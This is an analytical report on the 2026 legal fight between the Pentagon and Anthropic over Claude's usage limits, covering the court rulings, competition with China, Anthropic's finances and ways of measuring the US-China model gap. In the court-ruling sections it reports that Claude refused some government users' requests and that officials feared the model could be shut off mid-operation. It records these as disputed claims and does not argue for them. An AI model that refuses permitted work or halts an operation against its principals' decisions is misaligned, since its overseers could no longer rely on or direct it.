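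Trust is a better explanation than unpredictability, because every company's models are unpredictable and Hegseth had already decided to tolerate that. In his January strategy, as quoted in *When the court said Orwellian*, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how closely an AI system's behavior matches what people intend.

### Other suppliers and the race with China

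If Anthropic may keep two exceptions, the next supplier can ask for more. One exception might be easy to manage, but dozens would be hard, because a single operation might combine one company's model with another's mapping software and a third's drones, and officers would have to check each company's rules before acting. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, wrote of the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a mission-critical AI supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

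OpenAI's deal complicates this argument. By OpenAI's account, its contract contains prohibitions like the ones Anthropic wanted. If those go beyond the law, the Pentagon gave OpenAI the kind of terms it had just punished Anthropic for demanding. If they only restate the law, the Pentagon kept its principle and OpenAI got little more than reassuring language. The bargaining also continued after OpenAI signed. Within days Altman wanted to amend the deal, which he admitted looked "opportunistic and sloppy", according to Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026).

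The speed of that deal supports the claim that American AI doesn't depend on Anthropic. The Pentagon already had contracts with four frontier companies, and one of them was ready to replace Anthropic on classified systems the same day. On this view, critics confuse a company's interests with the country's.

That view is in some tension with the argument about dependence. If the military could easily replace Claude, Anthropic's refusal was an inconvenience and hardly a veto. Otherwise, losing Claude weakened the military, at least for a while. A defender can reconcile the two by saying that the Pentagon depended on Claude in February but wouldn't by September, and that ending the dependence was worth a one-time setback. That is reasonable, but it means accepting that losing Claude did some harm.

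Some defenders also thought that Anthropic's limits handicapped the United States in its race with China. Minevich noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had both accused Chinese laboratories of distilling their models, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. The Chinese army could then use the copies without limits, while an American company restricted the American military. This would matter in a war only if the two forbidden uses were valuable and the American military would otherwise pursue them, but Minevich had just said that they were largely forbidden already.

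Although he agreed with the Pentagon's principle, he did not think the designation was a good remedy. In the same article, he called Anthropic the country's most advanced AI company and predicted that the courts would strike down the designation. He also shared the critics' fears about China, warning that the designation could drive away Anthropic's commercial customers when the United States most needs the company.

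### What the D.C. Circuit decided

In April the D.C. Circuit had to decide only whether to suspend the designation while the case continued. The judges said that Anthropic's petition raised "novel and difficult questions" and left those for later. They compared the harm each side would suffer in the meantime, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having a court manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI technology, and from whom, during the conflict with Iran. A suspension would have forced the military to keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor".

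The judges quoted Amodei's own statements against Anthropic, citing his public assurance that the designation left the "vast majority" of customers unaffected and his remark to employees that the public saw the company as heroes. They accepted that Anthropic might lose significant sums it could never recover, particularly if other agencies copied the Pentagon. But they treated the damage as Anthropic's alone, and their order mentions neither a public interest in a strong AI industry nor the costs to contractors that had to replace Claude.

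On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk covered by the 2018 act. He relied partly on Claude's record of refusing government users' requests because of its built-in limits. Anthropic blocks some tasks outright, such as making biological or chemical weapons. It also trains Claude on a written "constitution" that, according to its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, includes respect for individual privacy and political freedom. Intelligence work might well conflict with those principles, even if the contract allows it.

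The other evidence was the two sides' disagreement over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in the overseas operation. Katsas wrote that this left the Pentagon uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed.

Neither fact suggests sabotage, which most people would expect a supply chain law to address, but the majority read the statute broadly. The act covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Under those definitions, a company that trains its model to refuse a task is manipulating it to deny a function. Katsas assumed that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant, because the definition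 "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented from this reading, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

The free-speech claim failed on causation. A company that alleges retaliation must prove that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took serious action against it, and that the speech caused the action. Katsas accepted the first two, but he wrote that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding and that the Pentagon had responded with a contract worth up to $200 million. When Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons in democracies, the Pentagon kept negotiating. The Pentagon acted only after Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" term. Hegseth had complained about "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "virtue-signaling", but Katsas thought such language is seldom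 a sound basis for judging whether an official acted lawfully.

The years of tolerated advocacy are good evidence for the majority's conclusion. The last few days are weaker evidence. Amodei refused the term in a public statement, which was both a business decision and advocacy, so the Pentagon would have acted at the same moment whichever had angered it. In August, Judge Lin had found unlawful retaliation in the parallel case.

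The majority ended by deferring to the executive. Katsas described the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. He recognized that powerful AI can also be misused, but the president and the defense secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. A judge can defer to officials in this way and still think their choice a poor one. The majority ruled that Hegseth acted within the law. It did not need to ask whether excluding Anthropic would leave the United States stronger or weaker against China, so the ruling is not evidence on that question.

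### Whether the Lockheed comparison fits

Minevich compares Anthropic to Lockheed Martin. Lockheed has no say in which targets an F-35 attacks, and few people would want it to have one. The comparison would be close if Anthropic had asked to approve individual operations, but its two limits ruled out certain uses in advance, in a contract that the Pentagon had signed. The Maduro episode fits the comparison better, at least if the executive was objecting to the operation and not just asking about it.

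The two companies also have different customers. Lockheed builds weapons mostly for governments, to specifications that its buyers set and largely pay for. Anthropic builds Claude mainly for businesses and the public, and the Pentagon buys a modified version. When Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business, Amodei could say that most of his customers were unaffected, which Lockheed could never say. A company that sells the same underlying model to millions of strangers also needs limits that a missile maker doesn't, such as a refusal to explain how to make nerve gas. And because Anthropic needs the Pentagon less than Lockheed does, it is more likely to leave if the Pentagon demands complete control.

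The military buys a lot of commercial software, which normally comes with a licence restricting its use. CCIA, one of the four trade associations that signed TechNet's brief for Anthropic, argued that the September ruling makes such open licence terms look like a security threat. Its members sell this software, so they have an obvious reason to worry. But most of these licences don't restrict what an army may do in a war, and a supplier whose licence did would presumably have met resistance long before 2026.

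In one respect, the government's case is stronger for AI than for missiles, which engineers can take apart and test. Justice Department lawyers told a court that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would hardware, Huamani (2026) reported. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A buyer who can't inspect a product has to rely more on the seller's good faith. But OpenAI's models are opaque too, so this is a reason for strict terms with every AI company.

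### From ending a contract to excluding a company

The Pentagon could have accepted all these arguments and simply stopped buying from Anthropic. *D.C. Circuit Review*, a column on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment, observed that the Pentagon invoked a rarely used exclusion law instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement. If the only concern is that officials must decide how to use force, ending the contract is enough, because a former supplier has no influence over operations.

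The argument from reliability also supports excluding Claude from military systems supplied by contractors. Claude reached the military partly through contractors such as Palantir, so cancelling Anthropic's own contract would have left the model inside systems that officers rely on. It is much less clear why a contractor must also stop using Claude to draft a training manual for the Army.

The statute allows exclusion only when less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. The majority, quoted in Bot Mutiny, answered that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and avoid the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining every contractor's every use of Claude. Convenience matters somewhat during a war, but a narrower ban need not have required thousands of individual inquiries. Congress had already limited Section 3252 to national security systems, and the Pentagon could have used that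 simpler limit for its ban.

Discouraging other suppliers from making similar demands is the only aim that a harsher penalty serves better. That aim sets no limit on how harsh the penalty can be, and neither statute mentions it as a purpose. Like the critics' case, it depends on other companies learning from what happened to Anthropic, but defenders expect those companies to become more cooperative, while critics expect them to stay away. Thayer wrote that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. After the September ruling, though, a company that already supplies the Pentagon can't be sure that the government won't take further action if it declines.

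None of this supports the boycott that Hegseth announced in February. Claude can't disrupt a military operation when a contractor uses it only for payroll, and the government's own lawyers soon abandoned the idea that contractors had to cut every tie with Anthropic. Contractors may still go further than the narrower exclusion requires. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely. If a company can't tell which parts of its software Claude wrote, eliminating the products could well be cheaper than proving that none of those parts ended up in a military system.

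## Views that allow some restrictions and reject others

Many people who accepted that the Pentagon could drop Anthropic as a supplier objected to the added penalty, which could lead a contractor to remove Claude from everything it makes. Others would accept strict limits on AI companies if the same limits applied to every company. A few doubt that the United States and China are in the kind of race where one company's troubles could make much difference.

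### Stopping purchases without punishing the seller

Anthropic itself says the government may stop buying its products but may not punish the company. Its lawyer told the D.C. Circuit in May that the government can just not buy Claude if it doesn't meet the government's needs, Bloomberg Government reported. During the winter negotiations, Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

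A company threatened with something worse has an interest in saying this, but some commentators on the right agreed. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* called the label "plain old bullying" but rejected forcing the government to use Claude. In *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank, Calvert (2026) objected to flimsy security allegations against businesses and to officials who attack businesses on social media.

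Judge Lin applied this view in a court order on March 26. Her preliminary injunction, which lasts until the final ruling, suspended the February announcements and the Section 3252 designation. She rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the statute lets officials brand an American company a potential adversary for disagreeing with them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic's bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026). But the injunction, as quoted by WFMD, only restored the status quo and left officials free to take any lawful action that had been open to them on February 27, before the announcements. The government appealed on April 2, NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported.

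### Lin's final ruling

By August 27, Lin had the government's internal record, which she called slim. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the whole rationale rested on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, dated March 2, three days after the president and Hegseth had announced their decisions. The government had also given up much of the memorandum's argument. On March 17, Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. His declaration a week later dropped that claim and discussed only the risk that a future version might be sabotaged. By the summer, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

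The remaining issue was trust. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown because Anthropic was acting in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin considered this close to an admission, because he had counted public criticism as part of the danger. She concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic, which violated the First Amendment. She also found that they had denied Anthropic a hearing before punishing it, exceeded their authority under Section 3252 and acted arbitrarily.

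The Pentagon's conduct after the designation also hurt its case. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed it, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Few officials would try to sign a contract with a company they seriously suspected of planning sabotage. The email could also mean that the Pentagon was using the designation to get the contract term it wanted. That would explain Michael's behavior without any grudge over speech, but it would hardly help the government, because Section 3252 is meant for keeping out saboteurs.

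The government had better evidence in Michael's account of a meeting on December 4, 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer in the middle of an operation could easily hear it as a veto. Lin did not think this evidence supported the memorandum's claim that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. The questions about the Maduro operation were weaker evidence, because Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

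Lin struck down the Section 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. She also ruled against eight civilian agencies, including the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security, that had stopped using Claude on the president's instructions. She fully rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. The Pentagon kept the right to choose its AI suppliers and to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

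The ruling on the civilian agencies limits the government's freedom to stop buying from a supplier. Those agencies described their decisions as "internal IT housekeeping", and an agency normally doesn't have to explain a switch to another chatbot. But Lin found these decisions unlawful because the agencies were carrying out a punishment. The same cancellation can therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on the reason for it. Hegseth and the president made this case unusually easy by posting their reasons, but other officials who want to punish a supplier could learn to keep theirs quiet.

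Thayer agreed with Lin that "national security cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review", but argued that her ruling undervalued what the Pentagon must be able to demand from a supplier it depends on. That objection would be stronger if Lin had forced the Pentagon to keep buying, but she did not. The government obeyed her injunction for more than five months and, by her account, could not identify any harm from it.

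### Henderson's dissent and the petition for a rehearing

The D.C. Circuit's majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of Section 3252, according to Bot Mutiny, but the law before it was broader. Judge Karen Henderson thought the broader law didn't cover Anthropic either. She wrote that it does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the case wrongly says she argued that Anthropic did fall within the definition of a supply chain risk.

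Her argument depends on the meaning of "manipulate". The statute covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Courts often read a general word at the end of a list in light of the words before it. Henderson thought the earlier words described hidden attacks, so "manipulate" should mean something similarly deceptive. As quoted by CCIA, she read the law as aimed at "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts". Anthropic, by contrast, had been open about its limits, writing them into a contract and defending them in public.

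The majority has a reasonable answer in the law's wording. Congress put "maliciously" before only one item in the list, and extracting data does not have to be malicious. The 2018 law also says "otherwise manipulate", which is milder than the "otherwise subvert" that ends the list in the older Section 3252. That difference could be deliberate, or it could be loose drafting, since Congress was not thinking about an AI company's contract terms in 2018.

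Henderson's stronger argument is that if enforcing a contractual limit counts as manipulation, any supplier with a limit that the Pentagon finds unreasonable already meets the definition. She warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated" a threat itself. A ruling about one supplier would then work as a general rule for all of them, even though Congress never debated such a rule.

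Anthropic made a similar argument on October 13, when it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It said the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also objected that the Pentagon skipped the notice Congress required. Anthropic (2026) had said in its appeal brief that it did not receive the formal March 3 determination until March 19. The majority had called any such error harmless, because Anthropic later had a chance to respond and Hegseth turned it down on June 3.

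Outside lawyers gave the petition some support. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argued that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own statements pointed to a narrower purpose, although he acknowledged that legislative history doesn't settle a case. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favored the executive. The petition was still pending on November 20. A rehearing would probably not lift the exclusion by itself, since the court declined in April to suspend it.

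Neither Lin nor Henderson relied on the race with China. Someone who agrees with them could believe that excluding Anthropic did no damage to American AI and still think it illegal. Their position also gives Anthropic no special protection as a national champion, a company the state favors because it sees the company's strength as national strength. Under their rules, the Pentagon could give up the best model in the world, provided it did so through ordinary purchasing decisions.

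### The same rules for every company

Some people think the dispute over one contract distracts from a gap in the law. The security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders called for two kinds of legislation in an essay on Anthropic and the Pentagon on Schneier's blog. Neither kind would depend on the conscience of a particular chief executive. If the public objects to AI in mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, Congress should restrict those military activities. If people dislike seeing officials pressure a company over the safety of its product, Congress should strengthen the legal protections in government procurement.

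Such laws would keep companies from gaining a competitive advantage by giving in to the Pentagon. Anthropic's refusal in February created an opening for OpenAI, but a company can't win a contract by offering something that the law forbids everyone to sell. The military would also know which uses were allowed before a war began. However, Congress would have to agree on the limits, and a law that permitted both uses would leave Anthropic's disagreement with the Pentagon unresolved.

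Amodei has proposed much broader rules. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published in September 2026, he called for slowing the development of the most capable models. Part 2, published in November, outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. The legislation would let the government block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause and pairs these limits with tighter controls on the chips China can buy.

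If a company produced two much stronger models in a year, the plan's waiting periods would add up to four to six months. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the older model in the meantime. Whether the United States could safely accept that delay depends on the size of the capability gap and whether China's companies would use those months to catch up.

The usual objection to a slowdown is that it helps China. Vice President JD Vance raised it in a May 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, when he asked what would happen if the United States paused and China didn't. This objection is harder to answer for a general rule than for the exclusion of one company. A general rule is fairer, but it could do more damage in the race because no American rival can make up the lost time if they all have to wait.

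Amodei's answer is the chip controls. In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a buffer to build powerful AI more carefully and still stay ahead. His plan needs both the limits and the controls. If Congress passed the limits without the controls, or smugglers got around the controls, Vance's objection would apply in full. Tighter controls would also handicap Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so Amodei has a commercial interest in them.

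Axios reported in "AI leaders beg" in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that an industry's established companies shape for their own benefit. Anthropic can afford outside evaluators and a legal department, while a smaller company might not survive the same requirements. The accusation is harder to dismiss because Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who all run or own large competitors, supported the September call. Their agreement could mean that the danger is obvious to people who see the technology up close, or that they would all like some protection from newcomers.

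When Sacks made the same accusation in October 2025, Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported a California AI safety law that exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue. He also said that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. This is a good reply about small companies, but it is less convincing for mid-sized developers above the threshold, or for companies that publish open-weight models and could not easily control what happens after release. The details of a law would matter more than anyone's motives. Still, it would be odd for Anthropic to want a rule that lets the government block its own training runs if its only motive were profit.

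### The Accord and the consumer investigation

The administration has tried a milder form of equal treatment. On September 29, 2026, four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

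The administration now asks Anthropic and its rivals for the same safety measures, while the Pentagon still excludes Anthropic from military systems. These policies are compatible if the Pentagon excluded Anthropic over a contract term. They are harder to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic is uniquely untrustworthy, because the Accord relies on companies to keep their word. It is too early to say whether the Accord slows anyone down. Companies of this size can easily afford an auditor, and a voluntary commitment becomes a significant burden only if someone enforces it.

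The Federal Trade Commission is investigating AI companies under a law that applies to almost every business. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, and it reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported. The commission already had the power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices, so it didn't need a new statute or a finding about national security.

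Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. This is the company's own claim, but design changes could matter more to the race than a lost contract because they would affect every customer. The case also shows a weakness in the demand for general rules, since officials can choose which companies to investigate even when the law treats them all alike. Two competitors received subpoenas, which is some reassurance that this was not another move against Anthropic alone, though it doesn't rule out political motives.

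### What the race is supposed to be for

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies Chinese technology policy, questions whether having the best model gives a country a lasting advantage. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) examines how earlier industrial revolutions changed the balance of power. Ding argues that the countries that gained most spread a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, through the whole economy. A common theory instead holds that a country rises by dominating the newest industries and collecting the profits before others catch up. Spreading a technology through the economy takes decades and depends more on having many competent engineers than on having a few brilliant inventors.

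Germany and Japan are Ding's most useful examples. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead economically because it trained many mechanical engineers and spread machine-based manufacturing across its industries. Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. Ding attributes its failure to do so partly to the wider use of computers in the American economy. In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2023), he found that China was much better at producing new technology than at spreading it.

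If Ding is right, both sides of the Anthropic dispute pay too much attention to who has the best model. Adoption would decide the outcome over 30 years, and moving contracts from Anthropic to OpenAI barely affects adoption. His theory also makes Amodei's waiting periods somewhat less worrying, since a country can spend a delay of a few months learning to use the models it already has.

Chinese policy fits this view to some extent. In August 2025 China's State Council issued an "AI Plus" plan that aimed for more than 70% adoption of intelligent devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China could meet these adoption targets without having the world's best model. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence that the Chinese government was racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable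 than people. He worried that American talk of such a race could help bring one about.

Others doubt that a lead would last. The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin and the China consultant Paul Triolo wrote in *There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race* (2025) that American chip restrictions had pushed Chinese companies to find more efficient methods. They favored cooperation over seeking permanent supremacy. If they are right about the effect of the restrictions, using them to enlarge Amodei's buffer would shrink it.

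The main reason to take a short lead seriously is that AI, unlike electricity, may improve itself. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Amodei suggested that a temporary lead could become lasting because AI systems would help build better ones. A country six months ahead might then extend its lead before its rival could copy its advances. Ding's history can't rule this out, because none of the technologies he studied did research. It also offers little evidence about a war next year, in which a modest lead in finding software vulnerabilities might matter more than decades of good engineering education.

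The doubters reach different conclusions about restrictions. Someone persuaded by Ding might oppose the Pentagon's penalty because it frightens ordinary users, or ignore it because OpenAI's model is good enough. Someone who sees no race at all would judge the penalty on its legality and fairness, unmoved by warnings that it benefits China. They would also reject the claim that Anthropic's two limits handicapped the United States against China.

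### The facts that would settle part of the disagreement

Some of these disagreements concern values or the meaning of a statute, and no evidence about China will resolve them. But most of the claims about competitiveness depend on three questions of fact:

- Did the restrictions harm Anthropic, and did any harm reduce the American lead?
- Could the military replace Claude without losing important abilities or too much time?
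- Did foreign buyers turn away from American AI because of what Washington did?

On the first question, almost everything measured after March is affected by Lin's injunction, which stopped the harshest measures. The government argued in court that Anthropic's valuation had risen and that the company still had its federal contracts. Lin answered that this was because of her injunction. Anthropic estimated that reinstating the measures would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, an estimate the district court described as unrebutted. Strong growth in 2026 would therefore be poor evidence about the effects of the boycott that Hegseth announced.

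The answer about the military matters most to the Pentagon's defenders, who argued both that the military depended on Claude and that other companies could replace it. How long it took to replace Claude, and how good the substitute was, would show which claim was closer to the truth.

Foreign buyers probably paid less attention to the Pentagon's contract terms than to the export order in June, which cut off models they were using or hoped to use. The order is therefore the better test of the critics' prediction, although it didn't last long. If a buyer complained but then renewed an American subscription, that would be weak evidence for the prediction.

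## Anthropic's growth and the American lead over China after the restrictions

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Those accounts are the best available evidence of whether the restrictions harmed the company. It is harder to tell whether any harm reduced the American lead, because researchers' estimates of that lead differ by several months.

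### What the company and its investors stood to lose

When Anthropic sued on March 9, its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, told the court that the restrictions put hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue at risk from Pentagon work alone. Across the whole business, the government's actions could cut that year's revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", according to Rao's statement quoted in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Rao had adjusted the larger figure for how likely each customer was to take a "maximal reading" of the restrictions, presumably the boycott in Hegseth's post. At a hearing the next day, a company lawyer cited the same forecast in asking for a quick decision, as Metz reported in *Anthropic tells judge it could lose billions If US shuns AI tool*.

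Rao's prediction of what frightened customers would do is consistent with the assurance Amodei had given customers four days before the lawsuit, because Amodei was describing what the formal designation required.

Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* gave a much larger figure by adding up everything that more than 200 investors had put into the company, half of it in February. Investors would lose all of it only if Anthropic collapsed, so the figure was not a forecast of losses. Axios thought a collapse was possible because Nvidia, which sells Anthropic chips it can't do without, also sells to the military. Hegseth's post, taken literally, would therefore have cut off Anthropic's supply of computing power.

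### Revenue, funding and new models

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third, according to prospectus figures in *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. Revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026, which was the first to fall entirely after the designation and included the 18 days of the export order.

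AI companies often report "run-rate" revenue, which is typically the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12 (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's was about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and had reached $14 billion by February 12 (Walker, 2026). It was above $30 billion by April 6 and passed $47 billion in May. So it grew by a little over half in the six weeks before the dispute became public, then more than doubled in the next eight.

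Growth later slowed to 47% in the third quarter, and the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. The explanations in the company's filing have little to do with the Pentagon, though a critic of the restrictions might see delayed damage. As Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on computing power it had bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. It also took a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Lower prices and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. Price competition is the simpler explanation for the discounts, though a customer nervous about the restrictions could have bargained for one.

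A company that pays extra for computing power at short notice probably has more demand than it can comfortably serve. If a defense contractor leaves, the company can use the freed capacity for another customer or buy less of the expensive capacity, so it loses much less money than the contractor was paying.

Investors also kept putting money into Anthropic. The company was valued at $380 billion around the time of the dispute (Fortune, *Can Anthropic's CFO sell Wall Street on an AI firm*). It raised another $65 billion in May, and its valuation was $965 billion when it filed to go public in June (Washington Examiner, *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*). On November 18 it priced its shares at $83, above the range it had expected, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most of any IPO in history,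 and the shares opened the next day at $111.50 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

Together the two rounds raised about $146 billion, more than twice the sum Axios had described as at risk. The investors knew about the danger. After the export order, the cloud computing analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026), "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk." Investors still gave the company ample money, though they may have paid slightly less for their shares because of the risk. A discount of 1% or 2% would be undetectable in a share price that moved by a third on its first morning.

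The prospectus is more pessimistic. Anthropic wrote that it "may experience material revenue losses" because of the government's actions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also warned that customers might delay or forgo purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. But companies have a legal incentive to list every danger they can think of, because shareholders may sue over one they left out. This filing's list runs to about 94 pages and includes human extinction. Unlike Rao's forecast in March, the warning about revenue gives no figure.

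Anthropic also kept releasing new models. It had Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on sale by June and followed them with versions 5.1 and 5.2. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and is open to everyone. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated November 9, announced that the new version produces answers up to 30% faster than the last one and costs less. The new version also formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, putting it in a form that a computer can check, in 30 hours. Planning and training a model takes months, so these releases partly reflect money Anthropic had raised before February. Any damage to research spending might not appear until 2027, although the sums raised since February make such damage unlikely.

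### One lost contract and a full boycott

Even if Anthropic lost the full $200 million of its Pentagon contract in a single year, the loss would equal about 0.4% of its 2026 revenue, or roughly one day's revenue in the third quarter. Its revenue for the first three quarters of 2026 comes to $33.2 billion, and the year's total will be about $50 billion if the fourth quarter only equals the third.

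A boycott by every military contractor would have cost far more. Rao's "multiple billions" is the only public estimate of that loss, and it is vague, so the table uses both $2 billion and $5 billion. The middle column compares each loss with the company's revenue rate in February, the figure executives and investors had when Hegseth made his threat.

| Revenue lost in a year | Share of the February rate ($14 billion) | Share of estimated 2026 revenue ($50 billion) |
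|---|---|---|
| $200 million, the whole contract | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| $2 billion | 14% | 4% |
| $5 billion | 36% | 10% |

If all the contractors had left, the loss could have been larger than Rao's figure, which allowed for the chance that many would stay. Losing a third of its business would have seriously hurt Anthropic, which was still raising money to pay for chips. By the autumn, the same loss would have been painful but manageable. The panic in February was therefore reasonable, even though the narrow designation cost Anthropic little compared with its growth.

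The table also leaves out the biggest danger of a boycott, which was that Anthropic could lose suppliers. By November the company had committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing power and the infrastructure for it. Many of the companies that could provide these also do business with the military. Anthropic had no obvious replacement for Nvidia, though it could have replaced a lost customer fairly quickly.

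### How to measure a lead in months

None of this says how far ahead of China the United States is. The usual method is to take the best score that any model from the trailing group has reached on some test, then look up when the leading group first reached that score. The time between the two is the gap. Dborin, in *Prediction*, describes the method for open-weight and closed models. (A closed model is one whose developer keeps the trained parameters private and sells access.)

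OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and DeepSeek released V3 that December. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, averaged each model's scores on four benchmarks and got 95.5 for GPT-4o and 94.1 for V3. If those scores count as equal, DeepSeek was seven months behind. Otherwise, it had not yet caught up, and the gap was longer than seven months.

This choice of threshold can change the estimated gap a lot. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, matches models by the score thresholds they pass. In the discussion below it, a reader tried to estimate how far behind DeepSeek V4-Pro was when it came out on April 24, 2026. The gap was five months if the reader matched it with Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from November 2025, but eight or nine months if the reader used two somewhat older American models, Grok 4 and GPT-5 Pro. The reply accepted both figures and admitted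 that some of the thresholds were judgment calls.

The kind of test matters about as much. Open models were roughly four to six months behind on the analysis's nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on its eight private ones, whose questions developers can't see. A likely reason is that developers train on public questions, deliberately or because the questions are all over the internet, so public scores overstate a model's ability. American developers can do this too, but the difference suggests that developers of open models gain more from it.

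The gap in months also grows by one day every day until a better Chinese model is released, and then it drops suddenly. A new American model widens the gap in points but leaves the gap in months unchanged. If American progress speeds up, the gap in months can shrink even though Chinese models are no closer in ability. For example, an eight-point gap equals four months when the leading models gain two points a month, but only two months when they gain four.

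### The gap before and after February

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. An early estimate put the best open-weight models an average of three months behind, or about seven points. Epoch AI later estimated that the average gap since January 2026 had been four months, or eight points. If the restrictions had noticeably narrowed the lead, the later figure would probably be smaller.

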